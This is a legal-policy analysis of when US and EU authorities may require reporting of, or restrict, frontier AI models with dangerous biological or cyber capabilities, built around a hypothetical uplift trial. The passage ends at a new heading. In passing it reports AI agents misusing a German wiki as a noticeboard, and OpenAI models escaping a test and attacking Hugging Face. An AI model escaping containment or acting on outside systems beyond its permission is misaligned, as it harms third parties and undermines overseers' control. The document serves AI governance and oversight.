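# When governments may act on a dangerous AI capability before any harm: United States, European Union and United Kingdom

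## What a dangerous capability finding is, and the example used throughout

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for abilities that could help someone kill many people or disable critical systems. The main worries are biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. A capability finding is the result of such a test. It shows what a model can do, or can help a person do, before there is any known misuse or damage.

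A finding raises two legal questions. The first is whether anyone must report it to an authority, and how soon. The second is whether an authority may delay, limit or withdraw the model because of the finding alone. The answers differ between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The second question became practical in June 2026, when a US government order took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline.

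### How a developer arrives at a finding

A finding usually starts from a threshold. Most large developers publish a safety framework, in which they name the capabilities they treat as dangerous and set out what they will do when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists nine developers with capability thresholds in their policies. The biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) differ in whom the model has to help and what the company compares it with.

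| Developer | Help for people with little expertise | Help for experts or well-funded teams | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using known types of weapon with catastrophic potential | Standing in for the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon | For novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
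| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without a human | For novices, the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level | A world without generative AI |

The comparison in the last column affects the answer a good deal. A new model that adds nothing to what rival models already offer can look harmless next to them but very dangerous next to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind sets its threshold against the no-AI baseline. A model that crosses the threshold can still go on sale, because when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that other companies' public models are just as capable and less well guarded.

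The thresholds are written descriptions, so no single test measures one directly. OpenAI begins with automated evaluations, whose scores serve as proxies. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. The company therefore adds probing by human experts and slower tests by third parties, then makes an overall judgement. It treats the capabilities found in any one round of testing as a lower bound, because better prompting and added tools may reveal more later. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to catch a model that might reach those levels before the next full assessment. It carries out a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, with a possible exception for small releases to trusted testers.

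Outsiders also produce findings. Developers hire specialist evaluators, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test models by agreement with the companies. How much outsiders may disclose depends partly on the terms of their access. For example, Anthropic bars the external reviewers of its periodic risk reports from revealing confidential information, including national security matters, but otherwise lets them publish their concerns.

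### Uplift, and why it is hard to establish

The most important measure in a biological finding is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. A model's score on an expert biology exam is a poor substitute, because a novice using the model may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and may lack hand skills that text can't convey.

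Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore tested people. They randomly assigned 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stand in for a sensitive laboratory procedure. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The funders, which included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

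Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is not statistically significant.

This result does not prove that the models gave no uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people finished than they expected. At the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Other results lean toward uplift. The AI group did numerically better on four of the five tasks (on one of them 68.8% against 55.3%, just short of significance), and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards, they estimated that AI access multiplied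 success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small hindrance and more than a doubling.

Apart from its sample size, the trial has other limits that could make it understate or overstate the danger. It could understate the danger because the participants were not skilled users of AI and every model in the study is now more than a year old. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to look at, and the heaviest users did no better than the others on the one task where the researchers could check. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial could overstate the danger because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some of the tasks were simplified. Even a high success rate would therefore not have shown that a novice could complete a whole project.

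Any authority that wants evidence of this quality also faces a delay. The sessions ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026.

Developers have not waited for such trials before announcing findings. In July 2025, while the participants were still in the laboratory, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and treated it as "High" in biology. OpenAI uses "High" for capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for capability that could open new ones. It chose the "High" classification as a precaution, without direct evidence that the system could enable a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI now describes it as a practice to treat models as over a threshold when it cannot rule out that they have crossed it. A null result like Hong and colleagues' does not contradict such a classification, because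 an underpowered trial can rule out very little.

Anthropic reports its findings using two levels from its policy, CB-1 (known types of chemical and biological weapon) and CB-2 (novel ones). In its June 2026 system card (a developer's report of its tests of a model) for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2. In September 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The same month, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cyber-security. None of the biological findings came with a report that anyone had been hurt.

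### Harm, breach and capability

A law can impose consequences when harm has happened, when someone has breached a duty, or when a capability finding reveals a risk.

The most familiar trigger for government action is harm that has already happened. For example, people have died or a hospital's systems have failed, and an authority investigates whether a model contributed. The EU AI Act's term "serious incident" works this way, covering a malfunction or event that has led to listed kinds of harm. A rule of this type does not require forecasting, but it applies too late to prevent the first attack with a biological weapon.

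Whether a company has breached a rule depends on its conduct. If a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, an inspector can check whether it did so without settling how dangerous the model is. This makes a breach easier to prove than a risk. But a company can test diligently, publish the results, keep all its promises and still have a model that makes a novice far more likely to succeed.

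Only a capability trigger lets an authority act against that company before anyone is hurt. It is also the hardest trigger to apply, because the authority must act on a prediction, and the evidence for it may look like the results of Hong and colleagues. A developer that expects to lose a product over a bad result also has a reason to test less, or to stop at cheap proxy tests that don't settle whether the model has the dangerous capability. A power to restrict would strengthen that incentive if it stood alone, but a legal duty to test would partly offset it.

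Wording can blur these lines because statutes often define a risk by the harm it might cause, even though a risk can meet such a definition before any harm occurs. The framework OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements counts a risk as systemic if it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

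A trigger can create a reporting duty, a power to restrict, or both. A reporting duty legally requires someone to tell an authority something, usually by a deadline. A power to restrict lets an authority legally delay, limit or withdraw a model. An authority that receives reports but has no power to restrict can warn and persuade while the model stays on sale. If it has the power but receives no reports, it depends on what developers volunteer, what its own testers find, or what it reads in the press.

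### The example finding

The following case is invented. A developer has 2 billion dollars in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, the unit the industry uses to measure training effort. The company runs a controlled trial in which novices attempt a difficult laboratory task, and 30% of those with the model pass, compared with 10% of those with only the internet. Nobody has misused the model, no safeguard has failed, and the company has broken no rule.

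- **Version A.** The company obtains the result before release, while only its own staff use the model.
- **Version B.** The company obtains the result after releasing the model in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.
- **Version C.** An outside evaluator, and not the company, obtains the result.

The developer's revenue and training figure make it large enough to be covered by the EU AI Act's rules on the most capable models and by California's SB 53, so a legal gap in this case cannot come from the company's size. The result is deliberately strong. A threefold gain is above the top of the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task with mid-2025 models, and with about 75 people in each group, as in their trial, a gap of 20 percentage points would rarely arise by chance. An official who saw these figures would have good evidence of uplift but no evidence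 that an attack was coming. A milestone is also only one stage of a longer process, and the figures don't show how well the company's safeguards would hold against a determined user.

### What the companies have promised to tell governments

Google DeepMind comes closest to a promise that would cover the example. If it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where that would help safety. This may include test results and plans for reducing the risk. Because the company itself decides whether the risk is unmitigated and material, a developer with the same policy in version A could decide that a model available only to its own staff poses no such risk, and not tell the authorities.

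Anthropic does not promise to notify a government when a model crosses either of its biological thresholds. For the novel-weapons level, it promises to identify the most worrying threat pathways, develop recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share both with policymakers. The example concerns novices, so it would most naturally fall under the lower level, which that promise does not cover. Officials could learn of version B from what the company publishes, which includes a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For models in internal use, Anthropic promises a public analysis within 30 days only if the added risk comes from automated research or from a model acting against its developer's intentions, so the biological finding in version A could stay inside the company until release.

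Under OpenAI's governance framework, when the company identifies an incident, it checks whether a law requires an external report or a voluntary commitment makes one advisable. The framework contains no separate commitment to report a capability finding, though OpenAI does publish test results when it launches a model.

These are promises, not law, and a company can rewrite them. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, and revised the threshold for novel weapons in May. The February version ended an earlier commitment to pause when safeguards fell short. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, examines that change. Anthropic now commits to delay only in certain competitive situations, though it can still choose to pause in others. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety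 Framework v3.1* criticises Google's document for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

A statute can make such a document legally binding by requiring the company to follow it. OpenAI (2026) presented its governance framework as an account of how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice. But a duty to follow a framework doesn't require the company to report a finding unless the framework includes that commitment, so an authority that wants to be told about version A needs a separate reporting rule.

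## What a developer must tell the European Commission

The European Union's main law on AI is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. The European Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, through a department called the AI Office. No article of the Act requires a developer to report a dangerous capability merely because it has found one. The Commission may still learn of one, because developers of the largest models must notify it of those models, assess their risks and keep records of their tests. Several leading companies have also signed a Code of Practice under which they send the AI Office a risk report on each model.

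The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. It mainly postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems and left the core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The articles on notification, systemic risk and incidents keep their 2024 wording in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

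### The first notice

Article 51 creates a class called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training the example model took thirty times that many. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

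Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition or the day the developer learns that it will, whichever is earlier. The developer usually learns first, because it has to reserve computing power before a large training run. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it should therefore estimate the total in advance and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The developer must include that estimate in the notice, to two significant figures, and explain how it was calculated. The Commission can receive the notice months before there is a finished model to test for dangerous biological capabilities, and a dangerous test result later does not normally trigger a second notice.

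As a narrow exception, a developer may argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, and the developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. A company with a model so far over the threshold would struggle to persuade it. If the Commission does agree, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially, as they would after a strong uplift result.

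A trigger based on general capability can also miss dangerous models. Under the guidelines, a model that can do only one narrow task, such as forecasting the weather, is not general-purpose, however much computing power was used to train it. By the same reasoning, a tool built only to design proteins could fall outside these rules even if it gave an expert real help in developing a weapon.

### Risk, records and incidents

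Article 55 also requires developers of models in the systemic-risk class to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyber-attack. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable damage to public health and public security. A developer must therefore assess and reduce the risk from the example finding, a threefold gain in novice success, before anyone comes to harm.

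Article 55 requires the developer to deal with a risk, but not to tell the Commission about it or send anyone its risk assessment. Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The developer must therefore have a written record of the example finding but can wait to share it until the AI Office asks.

The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026. One set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Officials can ask for all of a model's evaluation results, so they can obtain a particular finding without already knowing about it, although they may ask months too late.

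Apart from the first notice, only the incident duty obliges a developer to come forward unasked. It must report "without undue delay". Article 3 lists the outcomes that make an incident or malfunction "serious", whether it leads to them directly or indirectly:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
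- serious harm to property or the environment.

The example finding has led to none of the listed outcomes. The word "indirectly" allows a longer chain of causes between the model and a death, but the chain must still end in a death or another listed outcome. The lawmakers knew how to cover future harm, because they did so when they defined systemic risk in the same article.

A malfunction that leads to no listed outcome is not a serious incident, even if a model's readiness to help a novice might count as a malfunction. There is some support for reading the word that broadly. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, which fall under a different part of the Act, counts unexpected behaviour and significant drops in accuracy as malfunctions. DLA Piper (2025) points out that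 the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, so lawyers can disagree about which injuries are serious, but the example involves no injury.

Companies sometimes report incidents even when it is unclear whether they must. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki as a noticeboard. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, yet OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report. A Commission spokesman confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when, and nobody has explained which obligation it was meant to meet. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* concludes that there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour without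 concrete consequences. The example finding is further from the definition than the wiki case, in which the agents at least altered somebody else's website.

### Whether the Act applies before release

The developer in version A can first argue that the Act does not yet apply to it. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market. Placing it on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business, whether or not anyone pays. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The trial in the example falls within the exclusion because the novices worked in a laboratory and helping with weapons is not the model's intended purpose.

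Read literally, that would free the developer of every duty until release, but the Commission disagrees. Under its guidelines, a model's life cycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities, and the developer must assess and reduce systemic risk continuously from then on. Parts of the Act support this. A developer may have to notify the Commission under Article 52 before training ends, which would be odd if no duty applied before release, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development". But the guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The literal reading also has some support, because the duties fall on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who places a model on the market.

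The two readings are easiest to reconcile for a model the company later sells in Europe, and hardest for one it never releases. By the time a model goes on sale, the company must have assessed it throughout its development, even if officials could not have demanded the results along the way. Using an unreleased model in-house does not clearly change this, because recital 97 of the Act exempts a developer's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

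This question came up in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. TNW reads the Article 55 duties as starting only when a model is placed on the market, which would exclude that model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether the Act needs an update to cover models still in testing. After such an escape, the Commission can at least point to effects on real systems outside the company, which it could not do in version A because the model has affected nothing outside the trial.

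### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its commitments on safety and security apply only to models with systemic risk.

Signatories must look for any systemic risks their model might pose, and always examine the four that the Code lists in an appendix. One is the risk that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. A trial of novices measures how far a model lowers those barriers, so a signatory could not dismiss the example finding as irrelevant.

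The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with risk tiers that it defines and explains in its own safety framework. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. It must finish this process before releasing the model.

A signatory must finalize its framework within four weeks of the computing-power notice and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that its existing models have reached. If the company later finds that a model has a dangerous biological capability, officials may therefore already know that the company expected it.

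The finding itself would most likely appear in the Safety and Security Model Report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises the report's contents as the model's characteristics, the assessment of its systemic risks and the measures against them. The company must also be able to show why it considers the risks acceptable, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. It could hardly do so honestly if it left out the example finding. Signatories must submit the report by the time they place the model on the EU market. Measure 7.7 of the Code allows up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay.

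Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, a near miss, and any sign that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. The company must complete the update within a "reasonable" time, which the Code does not define in days, and give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

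The deadlines for reporting incidents are much firmer. They run from when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. ALLAI notes that for a disruption of critical infrastructure, the deadline runs from when the signatory reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and TNW describe most of the time limits, and the Code also sets one for deaths.

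| What has happened | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The five-day limit also applies to some events that are not among the harms listed in the Act. If thieves copied the example model, the company would have to report the breach even if the thieves had not yet used the model. The finding alone does not trigger any of these deadlines. A developer that is unsure whether it must report can still do so, as OpenAI did over the wiki. The Commission has published a reporting template and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

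### Who has signed, and what binds the others

The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign, according to GPAI Safeguards, an anonymous website about the rules.

A company that has not signed the Code of Practice must still follow the Act. It must send the computing-power notice, keep its test records, assess and reduce systemic risk, and report serious incidents without undue delay. It must also show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It does not have to submit a Model Report on release day, and its incident reports have no fixed deadline in days. For the example finding, the main difference is the lack of a Model Report, because the AI Office would probably have to ask the company for the information.

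CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that companies that sign the Code benefit from a presumption that they comply with the Act. That seems too strong, because the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for companies that follow European harmonised standards. Samwald and colleagues also write that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. By the same logic, a signatory that sends its Model Report late has not automatically broken the law, though it has weakened its easiest way to show that it complies.

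### Outside evaluators and employees

The reporting duties fall on the provider. An outside evaluator has none, and neither does an individual employee.

An evaluator may still go to the AI Office voluntarily, subject to any confidentiality agreement it has signed. It can also approach the scientific panel, which has 60 members, according to Arab48. The panel's tasks include alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, explains these alerts as a way to find models that may belong in the systemic-risk class. Signatories must also take account of relevant information that the AI Office, the panel or an initiative endorsed by the AI Office sends them or makes public.

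Employees are protected when they report to the authorities, but only for reports about breaches of the law. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to infringements of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. They may go to an authority without first complaining inside the company, and the AI Office has run a confidential online channel for such reports since November 2025.

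A dangerous test result is not in itself a breach of the law, so the directive may not protect an employee who tells the AI Office only that the model triples novices' success. The employee's position is much stronger if the company has left the trial out of its records. It is also much stronger if the company is about to release the model in Europe without assessing the risk, because the directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur. The directive's protections operate through the national laws of EU member states, so a researcher employed in California would probably have to rely on the law there.

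The Code partly fills this gap. It commits signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines alongside the allocation of responsibility for risk. The Code lists several signs of such a culture, including not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. That wording would cover a worker who reported the example finding, even if there had been no breach. But it is only an indicator in a voluntary code, and an employee who lost their job could not rely on it as they could on a statute.

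### The example finding under EU rules

In version A, the Commission already knows that the model exists, because the company had to send the computing-power notice when it planned the training. The finding doesn't require the company to send anything that day. If the company has signed the Code, the finding may lead it to review its framework, since a material change in capabilities is one of the Code's grounds for review. If it then revises the framework, it must send the AI Office the new version within five business days, with a note of what changed and why, but not necessarily the trial data. The trial data belong in the Model Report, which is due when the model goes on sale in the EU. If the company cancels the European launch because of the finding, or releases the model only in the United States, the report is never due. A company that has not signed the Code would disclose the result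 only on request, and before release it could cite Article 2(8) as a reason to refuse.

In version B, the research exclusion no longer helps the company, which must assess the new evidence, reduce the risk and record the result. How soon a signatory must tell the AI Office depends on its last Model Report. If that report assumed that novices gained little from the model, the trial undermines that assumption, and the company must submit an update within a reasonable time. If the company had already treated the model as over the threshold as a precaution, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, it can argue that the trial only confirms what it had assumed. The result could then wait for the next six-monthly update. A developer may have longer still for an older model, because models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview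 of the Code of Practice*.

In Version C, the duties depend on whom the evaluator works for. If the developer commissioned the test, it knows the result and has the same duties as if its own staff had found it. The Code also requires the developer to include available reports from such evaluators in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. If the evaluator tested the released model independently, nobody has to tell the Commission anything until the developer hears of the result. The evaluator could choose to send its figures to the AI Office the same day, sooner than either of the other versions requires. It would probably have no whistleblower protection, because it did not learn of the danger by working for the developer.

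## When the European Commission may restrict a model

The AI Office might receive the example finding from a Model Report, an outside evaluator or an employee. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate a model, demand safety measures, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, even if no one has been hurt. If the Commission's own evaluation of the model raises a serious concern, it can demand safety measures without proving that the developer broke a rule. It is less clear whether the Commission may take a model off the market without such an evaluation, and its fastest procedure requires an apparent breach of the rules.

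### From an alert to an evaluation

The AI Office's scientific panel can start the process by sending the office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act. It may do so when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts, but it does not need proof. It may use information it has gathered itself, which could include an outside evaluator's trial. The example finding looks concrete and identifiable because it concerns one model and compares two groups on one task. The risk would more easily count as "at Union level" if the model were on sale across the EU than if only the developer's staff in California could use it.

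An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers to assess the matter, after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not itself restrict anything. The Commission can also investigate without an alert, which is useful while the panel is new. The panel had held only its first meeting around the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

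The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91, it can demand the records that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

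Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office test the model after consulting the Board. The Office may test for compliance only if the information it has already requested is insufficient, but it may test to investigate systemic risk without meeting that condition. Given the example finding, officials could therefore test the model without first requesting information, even if they did not suspect the company of breaking a rule.

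Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission's testers can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the machines that run it. The developer must remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. For a biological test, this could mean switching off the safety filters, as Hong and colleagues did in their trial, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to answer. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the testers do.

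The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with this developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. That could be a problem because many of the people with the most experience testing frontier models gained it by working for the companies. The Commission can save time by appointing members of the scientific panel without a public call for candidates.

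### Whether restriction requires an evaluation first

The power to restrict is in Article 93. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to do any of three things:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, where an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" that the model poses a systemic risk across the EU;
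- (c) restrict the making available of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Point (b) requires an evaluation and a serious concern, while point (c) states no condition of its own. Either the Commission may use (c) whenever that is necessary and appropriate, or (c) is implicitly subject to the same condition as (b).

The wording favours the view that the condition in (b) does not apply to (c). The lawmakers put the condition inside (b) rather than in the opening words, where it would have covered the whole list. The structure of the Act also supports this view, because point (a) leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. If (c) required an evaluation, the Commission could not demand any measure from a developer that ignored Article 55 until the model had been evaluated. The developer could then delay a withdrawal by refusing access and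 risking a fine. Point (c) also refers simply to "the model", but if the condition applied, a model outside the systemic-risk class could never be withdrawn, since the AI Office can evaluate systemic risk only in models within that class.

The first argument for applying the condition to restrictions too is that the Commission would otherwise need to test a model before asking for a better filter, but not before asking the company to stop selling it. That would be odd, because legislators usually demand at least as much evidence for a harsher measure as for a milder one.

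A developer could go further and argue that (c) is available only against a company that has broken a rule, so a dangerous capability would not be enough. Recital 164 of the Act, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the ways to enforce compliance with the Act's obligations. But the recital also lists mitigation measures "in the case of identified systemic risks", which (b) clearly allows without a breach. The recital then adds restriction with the words "as well as", which do not make restriction depend on an identified risk. Recitals can help a court interpret an unclear article, but they cannot add a condition that contradicts its text.

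Practitioners and officials have mostly described the powers without addressing this difference in wording. Mondaq describes steps that escalate from requests for information to evaluation, then corrective measures and, "in serious cases", restriction. That fits the import view, but it may only be a prediction of what will happen. The Commission, in its own explanation of the powers, lists risk mitigation and restriction separately and does not make restriction depend on an evaluation. It says the AI Office may use its powers where informal talks with a developer are not sufficient.

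The stand-alone reading is stronger, but it gives the Commission less freedom than it seems to. The words "necessary and appropriate" apply to all three points, and EU law requires measures to be proportionate anyway. A court would ask whether a milder measure would have worked. For the example model, the company could block certain biological questions or offer the full model only to vetted laboratories. The trial did not test these safeguards, and the Commission would find it hard to argue that they cannot work if nobody had tested them. Even if the Act does not require an evaluation, officials would usually need one as evidence.

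Whether (c) requires a breach also matters less than it seems. Article 55 obliges the developer to reduce systemic risk, so a company that knew of the example finding and kept selling the model without adequate safeguards would probably be in breach. If its safeguards were adequate, the Commission would struggle to show that withdrawal was necessary. The question matters most when there is no time for an evaluation or the developer refuses to allow one.

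### What a "request" means

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For the example developer, with revenue of 2 billion dollars, that is 60 million dollars. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation. A request under Article 93 is therefore in effect an order, and a company could probably challenge it as one in the EU courts. The Court of Justice can also cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

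The Commission can enforce such an order only with financial penalties. None of these articles allows officials to shut down a server or block a website, so a developer willing to pay could keep a model on sale for some time. Article 101 grants a power to fine. It mentions periodic penalty payments, which would make a long refusal more expensive, but only where it explains how to set the amount, and it does not grant a power to impose them. If the developer has published the model's weights, a recall also cannot retrieve the copies that other people have downloaded.

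The Commission and the developer of a systemic-risk model may settle before the Commission imposes a fine. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The example developer might offer to keep the model from the general public until outsiders had tested a new biological filter. The Commission could reopen proceedings if the developer broke that commitment or if the systemic risk from the model changed significantly.

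### How quickly the Commission can act

The rules set few waiting periods. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019). The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. It must also give the developer at least 10 working days to be heard before taking the measure, unless urgency makes that impossible. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

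| Step | What the Commission needs | Shortest fixed wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation measures, Article 93(1)(b) | Its own evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern | 10 working days, after the evaluation |
| Restriction, Article 93(1)(c), if it stands alone | Reasons why restriction is necessary and appropriate | 10 working days |
| Either of these measures in an urgent case | The same grounds, and too little time for a hearing | None |
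| Interim measures | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | None |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach, or a refusal to comply | 21 days |

The rules set no fixed period for the steps that would take most of the time. If the Board took a week to give its view, the developer took another week to provide access to the model, and the AI Office spent two weeks on automated tests and expert probing, the Commission could request a restriction after about six weeks, including two for the hearing. If it insisted on repeating an eight-week trial with novices, the process would take about three months. If (c) stands alone and officials rely on the company's own trial data, the process would take about three weeks, with one to obtain the data and two for the hearing. In an urgent case, they could skip the hearing and act within days.

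The procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. This procedure comes closest to the speed of the US order of June 2026. But the Commission needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that a breach is apparent on a first look at the evidence. The example developer has broken no rule, so officials would have to argue that its safeguards were plainly too weak to satisfy Article 55.

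A developer could also challenge the emergency power itself. The Act authorised the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures. The developer could argue that only the EU's legislators can create a power to keep a product off the market. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described the regulation, while still a draft, as a procedural text that created no new substantive obligations. The Commission could reply that it is only doing sooner what Article 93 already allows. Even if that reply succeeded, the penalty for ignoring an interim order would be uncertain, because the provision on fines for disobeying a measure refers only to measures requested under Article 93.

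### Models that are not on the EU market

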